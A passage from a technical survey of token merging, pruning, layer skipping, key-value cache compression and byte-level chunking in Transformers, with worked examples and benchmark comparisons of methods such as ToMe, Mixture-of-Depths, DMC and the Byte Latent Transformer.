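ToMe's matching has a blind spot: two vectors in set A can't merge with each other in that layer, however similar they are. It also removes its quota even when nothing similar is left. In the last layer of the example above, six of 13 vectors have to go. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Accelerating Transformers with Spectrum-Preserving Token Merging*, presented a remedy called PiToMe in 2024. It first gives every vector an *energy* score, which is high when many other vectors resemble it:

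$$E_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(\cos(k_i,k_j)), \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge m \\ e^{x-m}-1 & x < m\end{cases}$$

The margin $m$ starts near 0.9 and falls to 0 in the last layer. To remove $k$ vectors, PiToMe takes the $2k$ with the highest energy and protects the others. It sorts these candidates by energy and assigns them alternately to A and B. Vectors from the same background tend to have similar energies, so they are usually adjacent in the sorted list and end up in different sets.

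Tran and colleagues report that PiToMe reaches 84.6% accuracy on the masked-autoencoding ViT-L without retraining, against 82.9% for ToMe and 85.7% for the full model. However, ToMe scored 83.9% in its original paper on a model with the same baseline and merging rate, so PiToMe's real advantage is probably closer to 0.7 points than to 1.7. After retraining, the advantage was 0.3 points.

ToMe merges patches from anywhere in the picture, so the remaining vectors no longer form a grid. This is a problem for image models that depend on the layout of the patches. Some restrict attention to square windows and need the same number of vectors in each. Others compute positions from rows and columns, as Meta's large image model DINOv3 does with a two-dimensional rotary encoding. *CubistMerge* (Gong and Lis, 2025) keeps the grid by merging in two passes. The first removes the same number of vectors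 from every row, for instance turning 14 × 14 into 14 × 12, and the second removes the same number from every column, which gives 12 × 12. Only direct neighbours can merge, so the remaining vectors keep their order.

Gong and Lis also drop the size-weighted average. In each channel, their merged vector keeps the value with the largest magnitude, because they reason that large values attract attention and averaging shrinks them. This makes the $\log s$ term unnecessary, which can cut running time by up to 3%. In tests on SAM, a model that outlines objects in pictures, it usually beat averaging by a few tenths of a point in overlap with the correct outlines. However, the method is a heuristic and is no longer exact when the merged vectors are identical. The merged vector has no record of its size, so in the earlier example it gets 0.731 of the attention when it should get 0.845. The provenance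 matrix also no longer adequately describes the merge, since different channels of one vector can come from different patches.

### Merging by order

Trędowicz, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *LapMerge*, published in October, dispense with pairwise similarity. A scoring module gives each of $M$ input vectors a mass $r_i$, and the masses sum to 1. LapMerge then cuts the sequence into exactly $N$ stretches of equal mass and averages within each. A hard cut would jump from one position to the next as the scores change, which would leave training without a usable gradient. So LapMerge spreads each mass around its position $p_i$ with a Laplace distribution, a peak whose sides fall off exponentially. Write $F_i(x)$ for the share of input $i$'s peak that lies to the left of $x$, and $b_\ell$ for the $\ell$-th cut. The weight of input $i$ in output $\ell$ is then

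$$w_{i\ell} = N\,r_i\,\bigl(F_i(b_\ell) - F_i(b_{\ell-1})\bigr)$$

For a peak of width $\alpha$, $F_i(x)$ equals $\tfrac12 e^{-(p_i-x)/\alpha}$ to the left of $p_i$ and $1-\tfrac12 e^{-(x-p_i)/\alpha}$ to the right.

With six inputs of masses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15, three outputs and very narrow peaks, each output must collect a mass of one third. The first takes all of inputs 1 to 3 and a small part of input 4, with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The second takes only input 4. The third takes another small part of input 4 and all of inputs 5 and 6. An important vector thus gets an output almost to itself, and one input can contribute to several outputs, which never happens with ToMe's groups.

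The exponential shape lets running sums replace the comparison of every input with every output, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to $M + N$. Reducing about a million vectors to 65,536 took 0.14 seconds, including the backward pass for training, compared with 7.2 seconds for TokenLearner, an older learned method.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the operator in a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An existing module selected the highest-scoring 10% of image vectors and discarded the rest. The new version replaced the selected vectors with averages but left their rotary positions unchanged. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the F1 score rose from 79.7 to 81.3. When 30% of the vectors were kept, the gain was 0.45, with a confidence interval that included zero.

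Trędowicz and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, keeping 10% of the vectors. LapMerge beat ToMe by 6 to 16 points on the four tasks that any of the models learned. It also beat the full-length Transformer, by 12 points on text classification. On that task, LapMerge scored 77.1%, plain averaging of equal stretches 75.1%, and ToMe 61.0%. Most of the advantage on text therefore seems to come simply from merging neighbours, with the learned masses adding a little more. The masses mattered more on pictures and nested arithmetic lists. The researchers expect the method to do worse where related information is far apart, as in some texts. The cuts also depend on the masses of the whole sequence, so a model couldn't apply LapMerge to text that it is still generating.

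*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that runs five full layers, scores each image vector with a small learned gate, and deletes the vectors with low scores. This is pruning by the definitions in this report, but Gu and colleagues call it merging because the early layers have already copied information from the deleted vectors into those that stay. During training, the gate adds a number $g_j$ between −22 and 0 to the attention scores of vector $j$, in the same place where ToMe adds $\log s$ to compensate for vectors that have been removed. Here, $g_j$ simulates the removal of a vector that is still present. At the deletion threshold of −7, it shrinks the vector's softmax term to less than a thousandth of its original value.

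When a learned gate deleted 80% of the image vectors after layer 5, Gemma 3, a Google language model that also takes images, scored 68.8 on questions about charts. It scored 76.5 with no deletion and 62.2 with a fixed rule that ranks vectors by attention. Deletion saved about 61% of the language model's operations. On scanned documents the loss was much larger, with the score falling from 84.5 to 58.8. Some indirect evidence suggests that information survives deletion. On the chart questions, another attention-based rule kept more of the patches that contain the answer than the learned gate did (27.0% against 23.3%), but the gate led to more correct answers (80.5% against 70.6%).

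### Why text is harder

ToMe-style merging does work in BERT, a text Transformer. Tran and colleagues merged away 20% of the vectors in each of its first three layers, leaving about half. After retraining, the model classified film reviews with 93.6% accuracy, against 94.0% without merging. The obstacles described above don't apply here because BERT has no causal mask, its vectors include position information, and the task needs one label per text rather than a prediction after each word.

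Models that generate text have none of these advantages. Lan and colleagues first tried a simple method that left the language model unchanged. They compared the embeddings of adjacent tokens and replaced each pair whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold with its average. The generated text often departed from the original, sometimes abruptly, even when the merged pairs were very similar. The similarities were so close together that no threshold separated good merges from bad ones, and a small change in the threshold merged far too many tokens or almost none.

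Their explanation is that tokens with similar embeddings aren't interchangeable. An embedding is only the input to a long computation, in which two such tokens can attend to different positions and affect later layers differently. The account is qualitative, with no accuracy figures, and it concerns embeddings before the first layer, so it isn't a direct test of comparing keys after attention, as ToMe does. Still, it suggests that images and text are redundant in different ways. Two patches of sky are redundant because either could replace the other, whereas two adjacent words are redundant, if at all, because the first makes the second easy to predict.

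The method Lan and colleagues eventually adopted uses this kind of predictability. They listed more than two million sequences of two to four tokens that occur at least five times in a large text collection. A small attention module turns each sequence into one embedding. They froze the language model and trained only this module, so that the model's next-token predictions match those it makes for the full text. Only consecutive tokens are merged, before layer 1, so no query sits between the members of a group. The merged embedding takes the position of the group's last token, and training compares predictions only from that position onward.

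On Wikipedia text, this removed 36% of the tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and raised perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) only from 13.4 to 13.8. Two methods that delete the same share of tokens raised it to 65 or more. Performance fell more on tasks that depend on exact detail. Removing a quarter of the tokens reduced the share of programming problems solved from 62.2% to 50.6%, even with a module trained on code.

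Xu, Harvill and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Sequences in the Latent Embedding Space*, merge every $K$ consecutive prompt tokens, regardless of content. They replace the $K$ embeddings with their average plus a learned correction, and lightly fine-tune the language model for each task. They point out that an embedding has far more room than is needed to identify a token. In the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, an embedding takes up 28,672 bits, while about 18 bits are enough to identify one of 151,936 tokens.

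With $K = 4$, accuracy fell from 99.98% to 98.46% on questions about the structure of a text outline, and from 93.5% to 91.4% on the sentiment of product reviews. In an ablation on code editing, perplexity was 1.364 for the uncompressed model, 1.453 with plain averages of two tokens and 1.447 with the learned correction, which closed only about 7% of the gap. Averaging, which had failed in the frozen model of Lan and colleagues, was nearly as good as the full method once the model had trained on averaged inputs. The main difficulty therefore seems to be that an ordinary language model has never learned to interpret a merged vector, and whether one vector can hold several tokens seems to matter less. The comparison between the two studies is loose, because Xu and colleagues tuned for narrow tasks and Lan and colleagues looked at open-ended generation.

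Merging text tokens also requires choosing how to number the positions of the remaining vectors. Lan and colleagues renumber the sequence after each merge, so tokens on either side of a merged span move closer together, while distances within an unmerged stretch stay the same. Gu and colleagues keep the remaining vectors' original position numbers. Lan and colleagues didn't test that alternative, and their experiments can't separate error due to renumbering from error due to the merged embedding.

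Almost all of the speedup comes from processing the prompt. Merging half the tokens of a 2,048-token prompt let Llama 3.1 8B process it 3.7 times as fast, but sped up generation by only 2.5%. The model still generates new tokens one at a time, and it can replace the stored keys and values of a group of tokens with a single entry only after it has generated the whole group. Xu and colleagues don't compress generated text.

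## Dropping tokens, skipping layers and compressing stored context

Merging keeps part of each vector it combines. A Transformer can also save work by deleting some vectors, letting some skip a layer, or shrinking only the key-value cache. These approaches differ in which positions a layer updates and which it can read.

### Deleting image patches

A pruning method needs a score for each vector and a rule for how many to keep. A common score in image classifiers is the attention that the class token gives to each patch, and *Top-K* keeps the K patches with the highest scores. EViT does the same but averages the discarded patches, weighted by their scores, into one extra vector. DynamicViT (2021) trains a small module to predict the probability of keeping each patch. A yes-or-no choice has no usable gradient, so DynamicViT trains with a differentiable approximation of sampling, plus an extra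 loss that holds the number of kept patches to a target. At inference it keeps the K patches with the highest probabilities.

*Which Tokens to Use?* (Haurum, Escalera and colleagues, 2023) compares ten reduction methods in one codebase. Every method starts from the same pretrained classifiers and reduces the patches at layers 4, 7 and 10, keeping the same fraction each time. A keep rate of 50% leaves 98, then 49, then about 24 of the 196 patches. The table gives the accuracy of the DeiT-S classifier at that rate on ImageNet and on NABirds, a set of photographs of 555 kinds of bird.

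| Method | ImageNet | NABirds |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 79.9% | 80.6% |
| Top-K | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| DynamicViT | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| ToMe | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Keep the patches nearest the centre | 74.9% | 72.1% |

ToMe, the merging method described above, did slightly better than pruning on ImageNet but lost more than five points on birds, where pruning lost almost nothing. Averaging may blur the small patches of colour that can distinguish two species, though this explanation is a guess. At a keep rate of 70%, ToMe and Top-K differed by less than a point on birds. A learned score wasn't reliably better than the simple one. At a keep rate of 25%, DynamicViT, which learns its score, reached 60.3% on ImageNet, compared with 72.9% for Top-K.

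Haurum and colleagues also measured how much the kept patches overlap between models. The patches that Top-K, EViT or DynamicViT kept at a lower keep rate were mostly a subset of those the same method kept at a higher one. The overlap between networks of different sizes was very low, even with the same method and keep rate. So the choice of patches depends heavily on the network as well as the image, and a map of the kept patches is weak evidence about which parts of the image matter. A pruning method's overlap with Top-K's choices only moderately predicted its accuracy, which suggests that many different selections work about equally well. The study covered only image classification and didn't measure speed.

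### A learned gate for bytes

The need for a prediction after every token makes text harder to prune, but it doesn't apply to an *encoder*, which only reads the input while a separate decoder writes the output. Kallini, Murty and colleagues (2024), in *MrT5*, used this freedom to shorten the input of ByT5, the byte-level model described earlier. Three encoder layers process every byte. A *delete gate* then gives each vector $h_j$ a number between $-30$ and 0:

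$$g_j = -30\;\sigma\!\left(w^\top \mathrm{norm}(h_j) + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and the only new parameters are $w$, $b$ and the scale inside the normalisation. During training, every later encoder layer adds $g_j$ to the scores of key $j$, as does the decoder when it attends to the encoder. This simulates deletion, as in the later image method of Gu and colleagues. At inference the model removes every vector whose $g_j$ is below $-15$, so from layer 4 onwards those positions are in neither the processed nor the readable set.

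With an ordinary softmax, the gate could appear to delete every vector without removing any information. If it gives $-30$ to every vector, the attention weights don't change, because adding the same constant to all scores cancels out. Scores of 1 and 0 still give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Kallini and colleagues therefore add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. In this example, both weights then fall to practically zero, and the model loses the information. A second term in the loss rewards low gate values, and a controller strengthens that term whenever the model deletes fewer bytes than its target.

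The clearest evidence that surviving vectors take in information from deleted ones comes from a toy task. A tiny model had to copy random letters but write D wherever the input contained ABC. It learned to delete every B, and also the C inside each ABC, which left the A to represent all three letters. It still reproduced 99.2% of sequences without an error, against 99.8% for a model that deleted nothing. Results from the full-size model also support this. Gates after layers 1 or 2 gave a worse loss than a gate after layer 3, presumably because attention had had fewer layers in which to copy information across.

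With about half the bytes deleted, MrT5 took 30.0 milliseconds per sequence, compared with 44.3 for ByT5. The saving is less than half because the first three layers and the decoder's own layers still run in full. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another in 15 languages, MrT5 scored 65.3% after deleting 56% of the input, and ByT5 scored 64.7%. On questions about a passage, MrT5 gave exact answers 68.3% of the time and ByT5 69.9%. A model that pooled bytes between predicted boundaries at a similar target rate scored 40.6% on the same questions. MrT5 also deleted bytes at different rates in different languages without being instructed to. It deleted fewer from Chinese, whose script carries more information per character, than from most other languages.

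The decoder-only model of Gu and colleagues has the same kind of gate after layer 5. Layers 1 to 5 cache the whole prompt and later layers cache only the vectors the gate keeps, so a generated word can attend to a deleted image patch only in those first five layers. In this model the gate also has to choose patches without using the question, because image tokens can't attend to text that follows them.

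### Skipping a layer and coming back

Deletion is final from some layer on. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, let a token miss one layer and take part in the next. Each routed layer has a small *router*, a learned vector $w$ that gives token $i$ the score $r_i = w^\top x_i$. The designer fixes the *capacity* $C$, the number of tokens that the layer will process out of a sequence of $S$. The cut-off $P_\beta(R)$ is the $\beta$-th percentile of all the scores in the sequence, with $\beta = 1 - C/S$. The update rule is

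$$x_i^{\ell+1} = \begin{cases} x_i^{\ell} + r_i\, f_i(\tilde X^{\ell}) & \text{if } r_i > P_\beta(R) \\[2pt] x_i^{\ell} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ stands for the layer's attention and MLP together, and $\tilde X^\ell$ contains only the selected tokens. Multiplying the output by $r_i$ gives the router a gradient to learn from.

Other tokens cannot read a skipped token inside a routed layer, because the layer computes keys and values only for $\tilde X^\ell$, the input to $f$. Raposo and colleagues state this restriction for later tokens in their discussion. The processed and readable sets are therefore identical inside a routed layer, and both are smaller than the set of vectors that exist.

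Take eight tokens and a capacity of 50%, so $C = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the router scores in the first layer are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The median is 0.5, and tokens 1, 3, 5 and 8 exceed it. With invented selections for two further layers, the sets are:

| Layer | Vectors that exist | Processed set | Readable set | Vectors that pass unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 7 |
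| 2 | 1–8 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |

The causal mask still applies. In layer 2, the query at token 6 can attend to tokens 2, 3 and 6. It can't attend to token 1, but token 3 could do so in layer 1 and may carry some of its content. Layer 3 is the first in which other tokens can attend to token 4, whose key is computed from a vector that layers 1 and 2 left unchanged. Token 7's vector passes through all the layers unchanged, and the model must still predict token 8 from it. Each layer compares 4 queries with 4 keys, making 16 comparisons instead of the usual 64.

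Raposo and colleagues got their best results by routing every other layer rather than consecutive ones, so that all tokens meet again in between, and by setting the capacity as low as 12.5%. On average, such a model updates about 56% as many vectors per layer as a standard one. For the same training compute, Mixture-of-Depths improved the training objective by up to 1.5%. It could also match the loss of the best standard model with as little as half the computation per pass. Choosing the tokens at random did much worse than both Mixture-of-Depths and the standard model.

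Generating text needs one more component, because the percentile depends on the whole sequence. Whether token 3 is among the top four of eight depends on tokens 4 to 8, which don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues train a small predictor to guess from the token alone whether it would be selected. The predictor was right more than 97% of the time early in training, and switching to it barely affected the loss.

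They also suggested a variant, not yet implemented, that would route queries separately from keys and values, so that a token could remain readable in a layer that does not update it. With half the tokens as queries and all of them as keys, the example would need 32 comparisons instead of 16. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described earlier, separates the two sets by a fixed rule instead of a learned router.

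The original rule is more reliable than the notation in later work, which can mislead on this point. *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing* (Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies $f$ to the full sequence in its equations, which, read literally, would leave skipped tokens readable. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with literature up to October 2026, writes $f$ as a function of a single token, which leaves out attention.

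Gadhikar and colleagues' own contribution, A-MoD, replaces the router with a score that the network has already computed. A token's score is the average attention it received in the previous layer, over all $H$ heads and all $N$ queries:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{\ell-1}_{h,\,ji}$$

A-MoD is easier to add to an existing model because it has nothing new to train. With the classifier ViT-Base on ImageNet, it reached 80.4% accuracy at 50% capacity, compared with 79.5% for the learned router and 79.3% for a model with fewer layers and the same amount of computation. At 12.5% capacity, A-MoD and the learned router were level on that model. A-MoD's token scores rely on the previous layer having processed every token, which holds here because routed and full layers alternate. They also suit images better than generated text, because under a causal mask the newest token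 would have received attention only from itself.

Image tokens have been the main target for other adaptations. *γ-MoD* (2024) cut the computation of LLaVA-HR, a model that answers questions about images, by 51.6%, with an average performance drop of 1.5%. *VideoLLM-MoD* makes redundant video tokens skip layers instead of removing them, on the grounds that removal can lose visual details needed to answer a later question.

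### Merging inside the cache

Compressing the cache doesn't change the set of tokens that each layer processes. A token that shares a cache entry with its neighbour can therefore still make its own prediction, which avoids one of the problems with merging text tokens.

Nawrot, Łańcucki and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Memory Compression* (DMC), make one decision for each new key-value pair in each head: append it to the cache as usual, or average it into the last entry. The method reads the decision $\alpha_t$ from the first number of the key and an importance weight $\omega_t$ from the first number of the query, so it adds no parameters. When $\alpha_t = 1$, the last entry changes to

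$$K_{\text{last}} \leftarrow \frac{z_{t-1}\,K_{\text{last}} + \omega_t\,k_t}{z_t}, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \omega_t$$

and the values follow the same rule. When $\alpha_t = 0$, the pair opens a new entry and $z_t = \omega_t$.

Suppose the decisions for five tokens are append, merge, merge, append, merge, with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.3. The cache ends up with two entries, a compression ratio of 2.5, and its provenance matrix is

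$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the matrix after token 5. The query at token 2 attended to a first entry made of tokens 1 and 2 only, a version unavailable to later queries. Describing what each query could attend to therefore takes one matrix per step for each head, because each head merges tokens independently. During training the model computes all the intermediate versions in parallel and masks the outdated ones. Attention over the shortened cache has no counterpart to ToMe's size correction, so the model has to adapt to merged entries through training.

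Nawrot and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on 2% to 8% as much data as it was first trained on. The loss fixes only the overall compression ratio, and the models learned to compress mostly the deeper layers. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model with two methods that need no training. TOVA evicts the entry that the latest token attends to least, and H2O keeps recent entries plus those that have received the most attention. The first number in each cell is accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the second is the percentage of programming problems solved.

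| Cache reduced | DMC | TOVA | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45.2 / 15.2 | 44.9 / 6.1 | 45.2 / 9.8 |
| 4 times | 43.9 / 16.5 | 43.4 / 1.8 | 41.1 / 4.9 |
| 8 times | 41.8 / 16.5 | 38.7 / 0.0 | 32.5 / 0.6 |

The uncompressed model scored 44.6 and 14.0. DMC's better programming scores probably reflect the extra training more than the compression, as Nawrot and colleagues suspect, and that training also gives it an advantage over both eviction methods. But the eviction methods score very poorly on code at ratios where they still do reasonably well on MMLU. Writing a program requires many exact details to stay available until the model finishes, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one short answer. Because a smaller cache leaves room for more simultaneous requests, DMC raised the number of tokens generated per second by up to 3.9 times at a ratio of 4 and up to 7 times at a ratio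 of 8.

DMC's heads end up with caches of different lengths, which standard software can't store as one rectangular block. *KVCompose* (2025) lets heads keep different tokens in shared slots, and it needs neither special storage nor training. It scores each token for each head, mainly by the strongest attention the token receives there, and sorts the tokens separately in every head. Slot 1 holds each head's top token, slot 2 each head's second, and so on. If a layer has two heads and keeps two slots, and one head ranks four tokens in the order 4, 1, 3, 2 and the other in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the first head can read tokens 1 and 4, the second can read 2 and 4, and the layer loses only token 3. To decide how many slots each layer gets, the method ranks the slots of all layers together by their average score.

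On a set of retrieval, tracing and question-answering tasks with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, *KVCompose* could remove 70% of the cache on average before accuracy fell by a tenth, compared with 54% for the next-best method. When a loss of a fifth was allowed, it removed 80%. These shares correspond to compression ratios of about 3.3 and 5, the measure used for DMC. However, on Qwen2.5-7B, with token scores tailored to the known task, two other methods removed more than *KVCompose* at the one-tenth limit.

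### A common benchmark

Each of these methods was evaluated with its own models and tests. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compares four training-free methods on the same two models, but doesn't include DMC or *KVCompose*. KIVI and TurboQuant store every entry with fewer bits, so the model can still read all of them. SnapKV keeps the quarter of the prompt's entries that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

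The fourth method, CaM, merges. If a query would give weights $a_k$ and $a_j$ to an evicted entry and a retained one, replacing the retained value $V_j$ with $V_j + (a_k/a_j)V_k$ leaves that query's output unchanged, apart from the effect of renormalising the weights. Future weights are unknown, so CaM spreads the evicted value evenly over several neighbours. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, each on its task's own scale:

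| Task | Full cache | KIVI, 4 bits | SnapKV | CaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several documents (HotpotQA) | 55.7 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Trivia questions | 91.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| Summaries of news stories | 27.2 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 17.6 |

Agrawal and Mayer conclude that compression need not reduce accuracy and can even improve it, which seems to give merging too much credit. CaM's compression ratio ranged from 1.0 (no compression) on questions about long stories to 14.2 on government reports. They attribute this range to how redundant the texts are, but the lengths of the output and the prompt seem to explain it more simply. CaM ran its first compression pass only after generating 32 tokens, and each pass cut the cache to 1,024 entries. Short answers end before the first pass, whereas summaries are long enough to trigger it. For summaries, the ratio is then roughly the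 prompt length divided by 1,024, which fits the measured 3.1, 6.0 and 13.8 for reports of under 4,000, 4,000 to 8,000 and over 8,000 tokens.

If that is right, CaM beat the full cache on question answering while compressing little or nothing, so some of its lead must have another cause. The software may be one, since CaM and SnapKV ran in a different code library from the full-cache baseline. On the other model, Mistral 7B, CaM and SnapKV both scored about three points below the full cache on HotpotQA. On summarisation, where CaM probably did compress, it lost about a third of its score on both models.

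## Grouping bytes by a rule or a separate predictor

The simplest byte-level models with variable-length chunks set the boundaries with a fixed rule or a small separate model, so the main model doesn't have to learn where to place them.

### Three networks

These models have three parts. An *encoder*, a small Transformer over bytes, gives each byte a vector that reflects the bytes before it. The model combines the vectors of each chunk into one, and the *main network*, a large Transformer, processes only those chunk vectors. A small *decoder* then uses the main network's outputs and the encoder's byte vectors to predict the next byte at every position. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), the encoder has 20 million parameters, the main network 6.4 billion and the decoder 120 million.

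The main network can't finish with a chunk before the chunk is complete. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, write the decoder's input at byte $n$ of chunk $\ell$ as

$$u_n = \begin{cases} z_{\ell-1} + x_n & \text{if } n \text{ is not the last byte of the chunk} \\ z_\ell + x_n & \text{if it is} \end{cases}$$

where $x_n$ is the encoder's vector and $z_\ell$ the main network's output for chunk $\ell$. The decoder uses $u_n$ to predict byte $n+1$. It therefore predicts the first byte of each chunk from a fresh output, and the remaining bytes from one that gets more out of date as the chunk goes on. Zheng and colleagues call this *patch lag*. It explains what a good boundary rule should do, which is to end a chunk just before a byte that is hard to predict.

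### Cutting after spaces

*SpaceByte* splits text at spaces because the first letter of a word is usually the hardest to predict. It calls a byte *space-like* if it doesn't encode a letter, a digit or the continuation of a multi-byte character. A chunk ends after each space-like byte, unless the previous byte is also space-like. The model pads the vector at each boundary with zeros to widen it before the main network, and removes the extra channels afterwards.

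Each model in the table had a training budget of $10^{19}$ operations. Each figure is the lowest bits per byte among many combinations of width and depth.

| Model | Old books | arXiv papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer, GPT-2 tokeniser | 1.013 | 0.796 | 0.554 |
| Subword Transformer, tokeniser trained on the same data | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.508 |
| MEGABYTE (fixed chunks) | 1.083 | 0.822 | 0.570 |
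| SpaceByte with fixed chunks | 1.112 | 0.804 | 0.552 |
| SpaceByte | 1.009 | 0.748 | 0.500 |

Replacing SpaceByte's space rule with fixed chunks of about the same average length raised the loss by 7% to 10%. With the rule, SpaceByte roughly matched the better subword model, doing 2% worse on books and 2% to 3% better on papers and code.

Under this rule, the designer can't control chunk length, which is about six bytes on books and papers and eight on code. *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) gets longer units by applying word boundaries repeatedly, so one stage works on words, the next on pairs of words and the last on groups of four.

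### Cutting where the next byte is uncertain

BLT replaces the assumption about words with a measurement. A separate byte-level language model, the *entropy model*, gives a probability $p_e$ to each of the 256 possible values of the next byte. The entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the prediction is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

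With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally likely. *Byte Latent Transformer* tests two rules for starting a new chunk at byte $i$:

$$\text{global: } H(x_i) > \theta_g \qquad\qquad \text{monotonic: } H(x_i) - H(x_{i-1}) > \theta_r$$

The global rule starts a new chunk wherever uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the monotonic rule does so wherever uncertainty rises by more than a threshold from one byte to the next. The designer sets the threshold so that chunks have a chosen average length on the training data.

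The example phrase is *a redwood*, with a dot marking the space. The entropies are invented, and the thresholds are $\theta_g = 2.0$ and $\theta_r = 1.0$ bits.

| Byte | a | · | r | e | d | w | o | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative entropy | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change | – | −2.5 | +3.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | +1.2 | −2.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The first byte always starts a chunk. The global rule also cuts before *r*, *e* and *w*, which gives "a·", "r", "ed" and "wood". The monotonic rule does not cut before *e*, where entropy is high but falling, so it gives "a·", "red" and "wood". The space rule gives "a·" and "redwood". Under both entropy rules, the main network has just processed the end of *red* when the decoder chooses between *w* and the other bytes that could follow. Under the space rule, the main network's latest output at that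 point was computed before the *r*.

The entropy model also learns from its context, so a phrase repeated in each answer to a multiple-choice question becomes predictable. From the second occurrence on, the phrase falls into very long chunks, and the main network hardly runs there. To limit this in its largest training run, BLT clears the entropy model's context at each new line and uses the monotonic rule, which is less sensitive to this drift in entropy.

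### From bytes to chunks by attention

SpaceByte copies one byte's vector per chunk into the main network, whereas BLT combines information from all of a chunk's bytes through *cross-attention*, in which queries come from one sequence and keys and values from another. In the encoder, each chunk's queries start from the channel-by-channel maximum of its byte vectors and can attend only to that chunk's bytes. The main network's vectors are wider than the encoder's, so the model uses several queries per chunk and concatenates their outputs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two outputs of width 1,024 form one chunk vector of width 2,048. Before every decoder layer, another cross-attention step takes its queries from the bytes and its keys and values from the main network's outputs.

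The encoder can be very small because BLT gives it a large memory of common strings. For each byte, it takes the strings of three to eight bytes that end there. For the last letter of *redwood* these are "ood", "wood", "dwood", "edwood", "redwood" and "·redwood". There are far too many possible strings to list, so a *hash function* turns each one into a row number in a table of fixed size:

$$\mathrm{row}_n(i) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_{i-j+1}\,a^{\,j-1}\Big) \bmod |E_n|, \qquad e_i = \frac{1}{7}\Big(x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n[\mathrm{row}_n(i)]\Big)$$

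Here $b_i$ is the value of byte $i$, $a$ is a ten-digit prime, $x_i$ is the ordinary byte embedding and $E_n$ is the learned table for strings of length $n$. Unrelated strings can map to the same row of $E_n$ and share an embedding, but the sum always includes the byte's own embedding.

In a 1-billion-parameter model, the tables lowered the loss from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte. In a separate ablation, cross-attention in every decoder layer and the last encoder layer lowered it from 0.866 to 0.846. With the tables in place, a one-layer encoder was enough. A lookup takes almost no computation, but the tables take up memory. *From Characters to Tokens* (Dolga, Maystre and colleagues, 2025) compared small models built around the same main network. The BLT-style versions had 351 million parameters, and the subword model had 123 million.

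### Scaling against subword models

The first experiment in *Byte Latent Transformer* compares subword Transformers of 1 to 8 billion parameters with BLT models whose main networks have the same size and layout. Each pair trains on the same data, in the ratio of data to parameters that works best for subword models. All models see about 8,000 bytes of context on average, so longer chunks don't lengthen the context. BLT with short chunks matched or beat subword models using the Llama 3 tokeniser at every size. With 8-byte chunks, BLT did worse than subword models using the weaker Llama 2 tokeniser at the smallest size but overtook them at around 7 billion parameters, while needing nearly 50% less computation to run. An imitation of SpaceByte did much worse than the Llama 3 subword models, but space boundaries combined with BLT's cross-attention and string tables performed almost as well as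 entropy boundaries. Much of the improvement therefore came from the architecture rather than the method of choosing boundaries.

A second experiment instead fixes the compute per byte needed to run the model. Longer chunks mean fewer steps, so the main network can be larger for the same compute. At about 2.1 billion operations per byte, the Llama 2 tokeniser allows a model of 3.6 billion parameters, 6-byte chunks allow 5.2 billion and 8-byte chunks 6.6 billion. The subword models were better after short training. BLT overtook them at about 1 trillion bytes, 2.5 times the optimal amount of data for the subword model.

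The largest run trained 8-billion-parameter models with equal training compute on a dataset of about 4 trillion bytes. Their average scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and programming were:

| Model | Average score | Bytes per chunk or token |
|---|---|---|
| Subword, Llama 3 tokeniser | 60.0 | 4.4 |
| BLT, space rule | 58.0 | 6.1 |
| BLT, global entropy rule | 59.7 | 4.5 |
| BLT, monotonic entropy rule | 61.1 | 4.5 |

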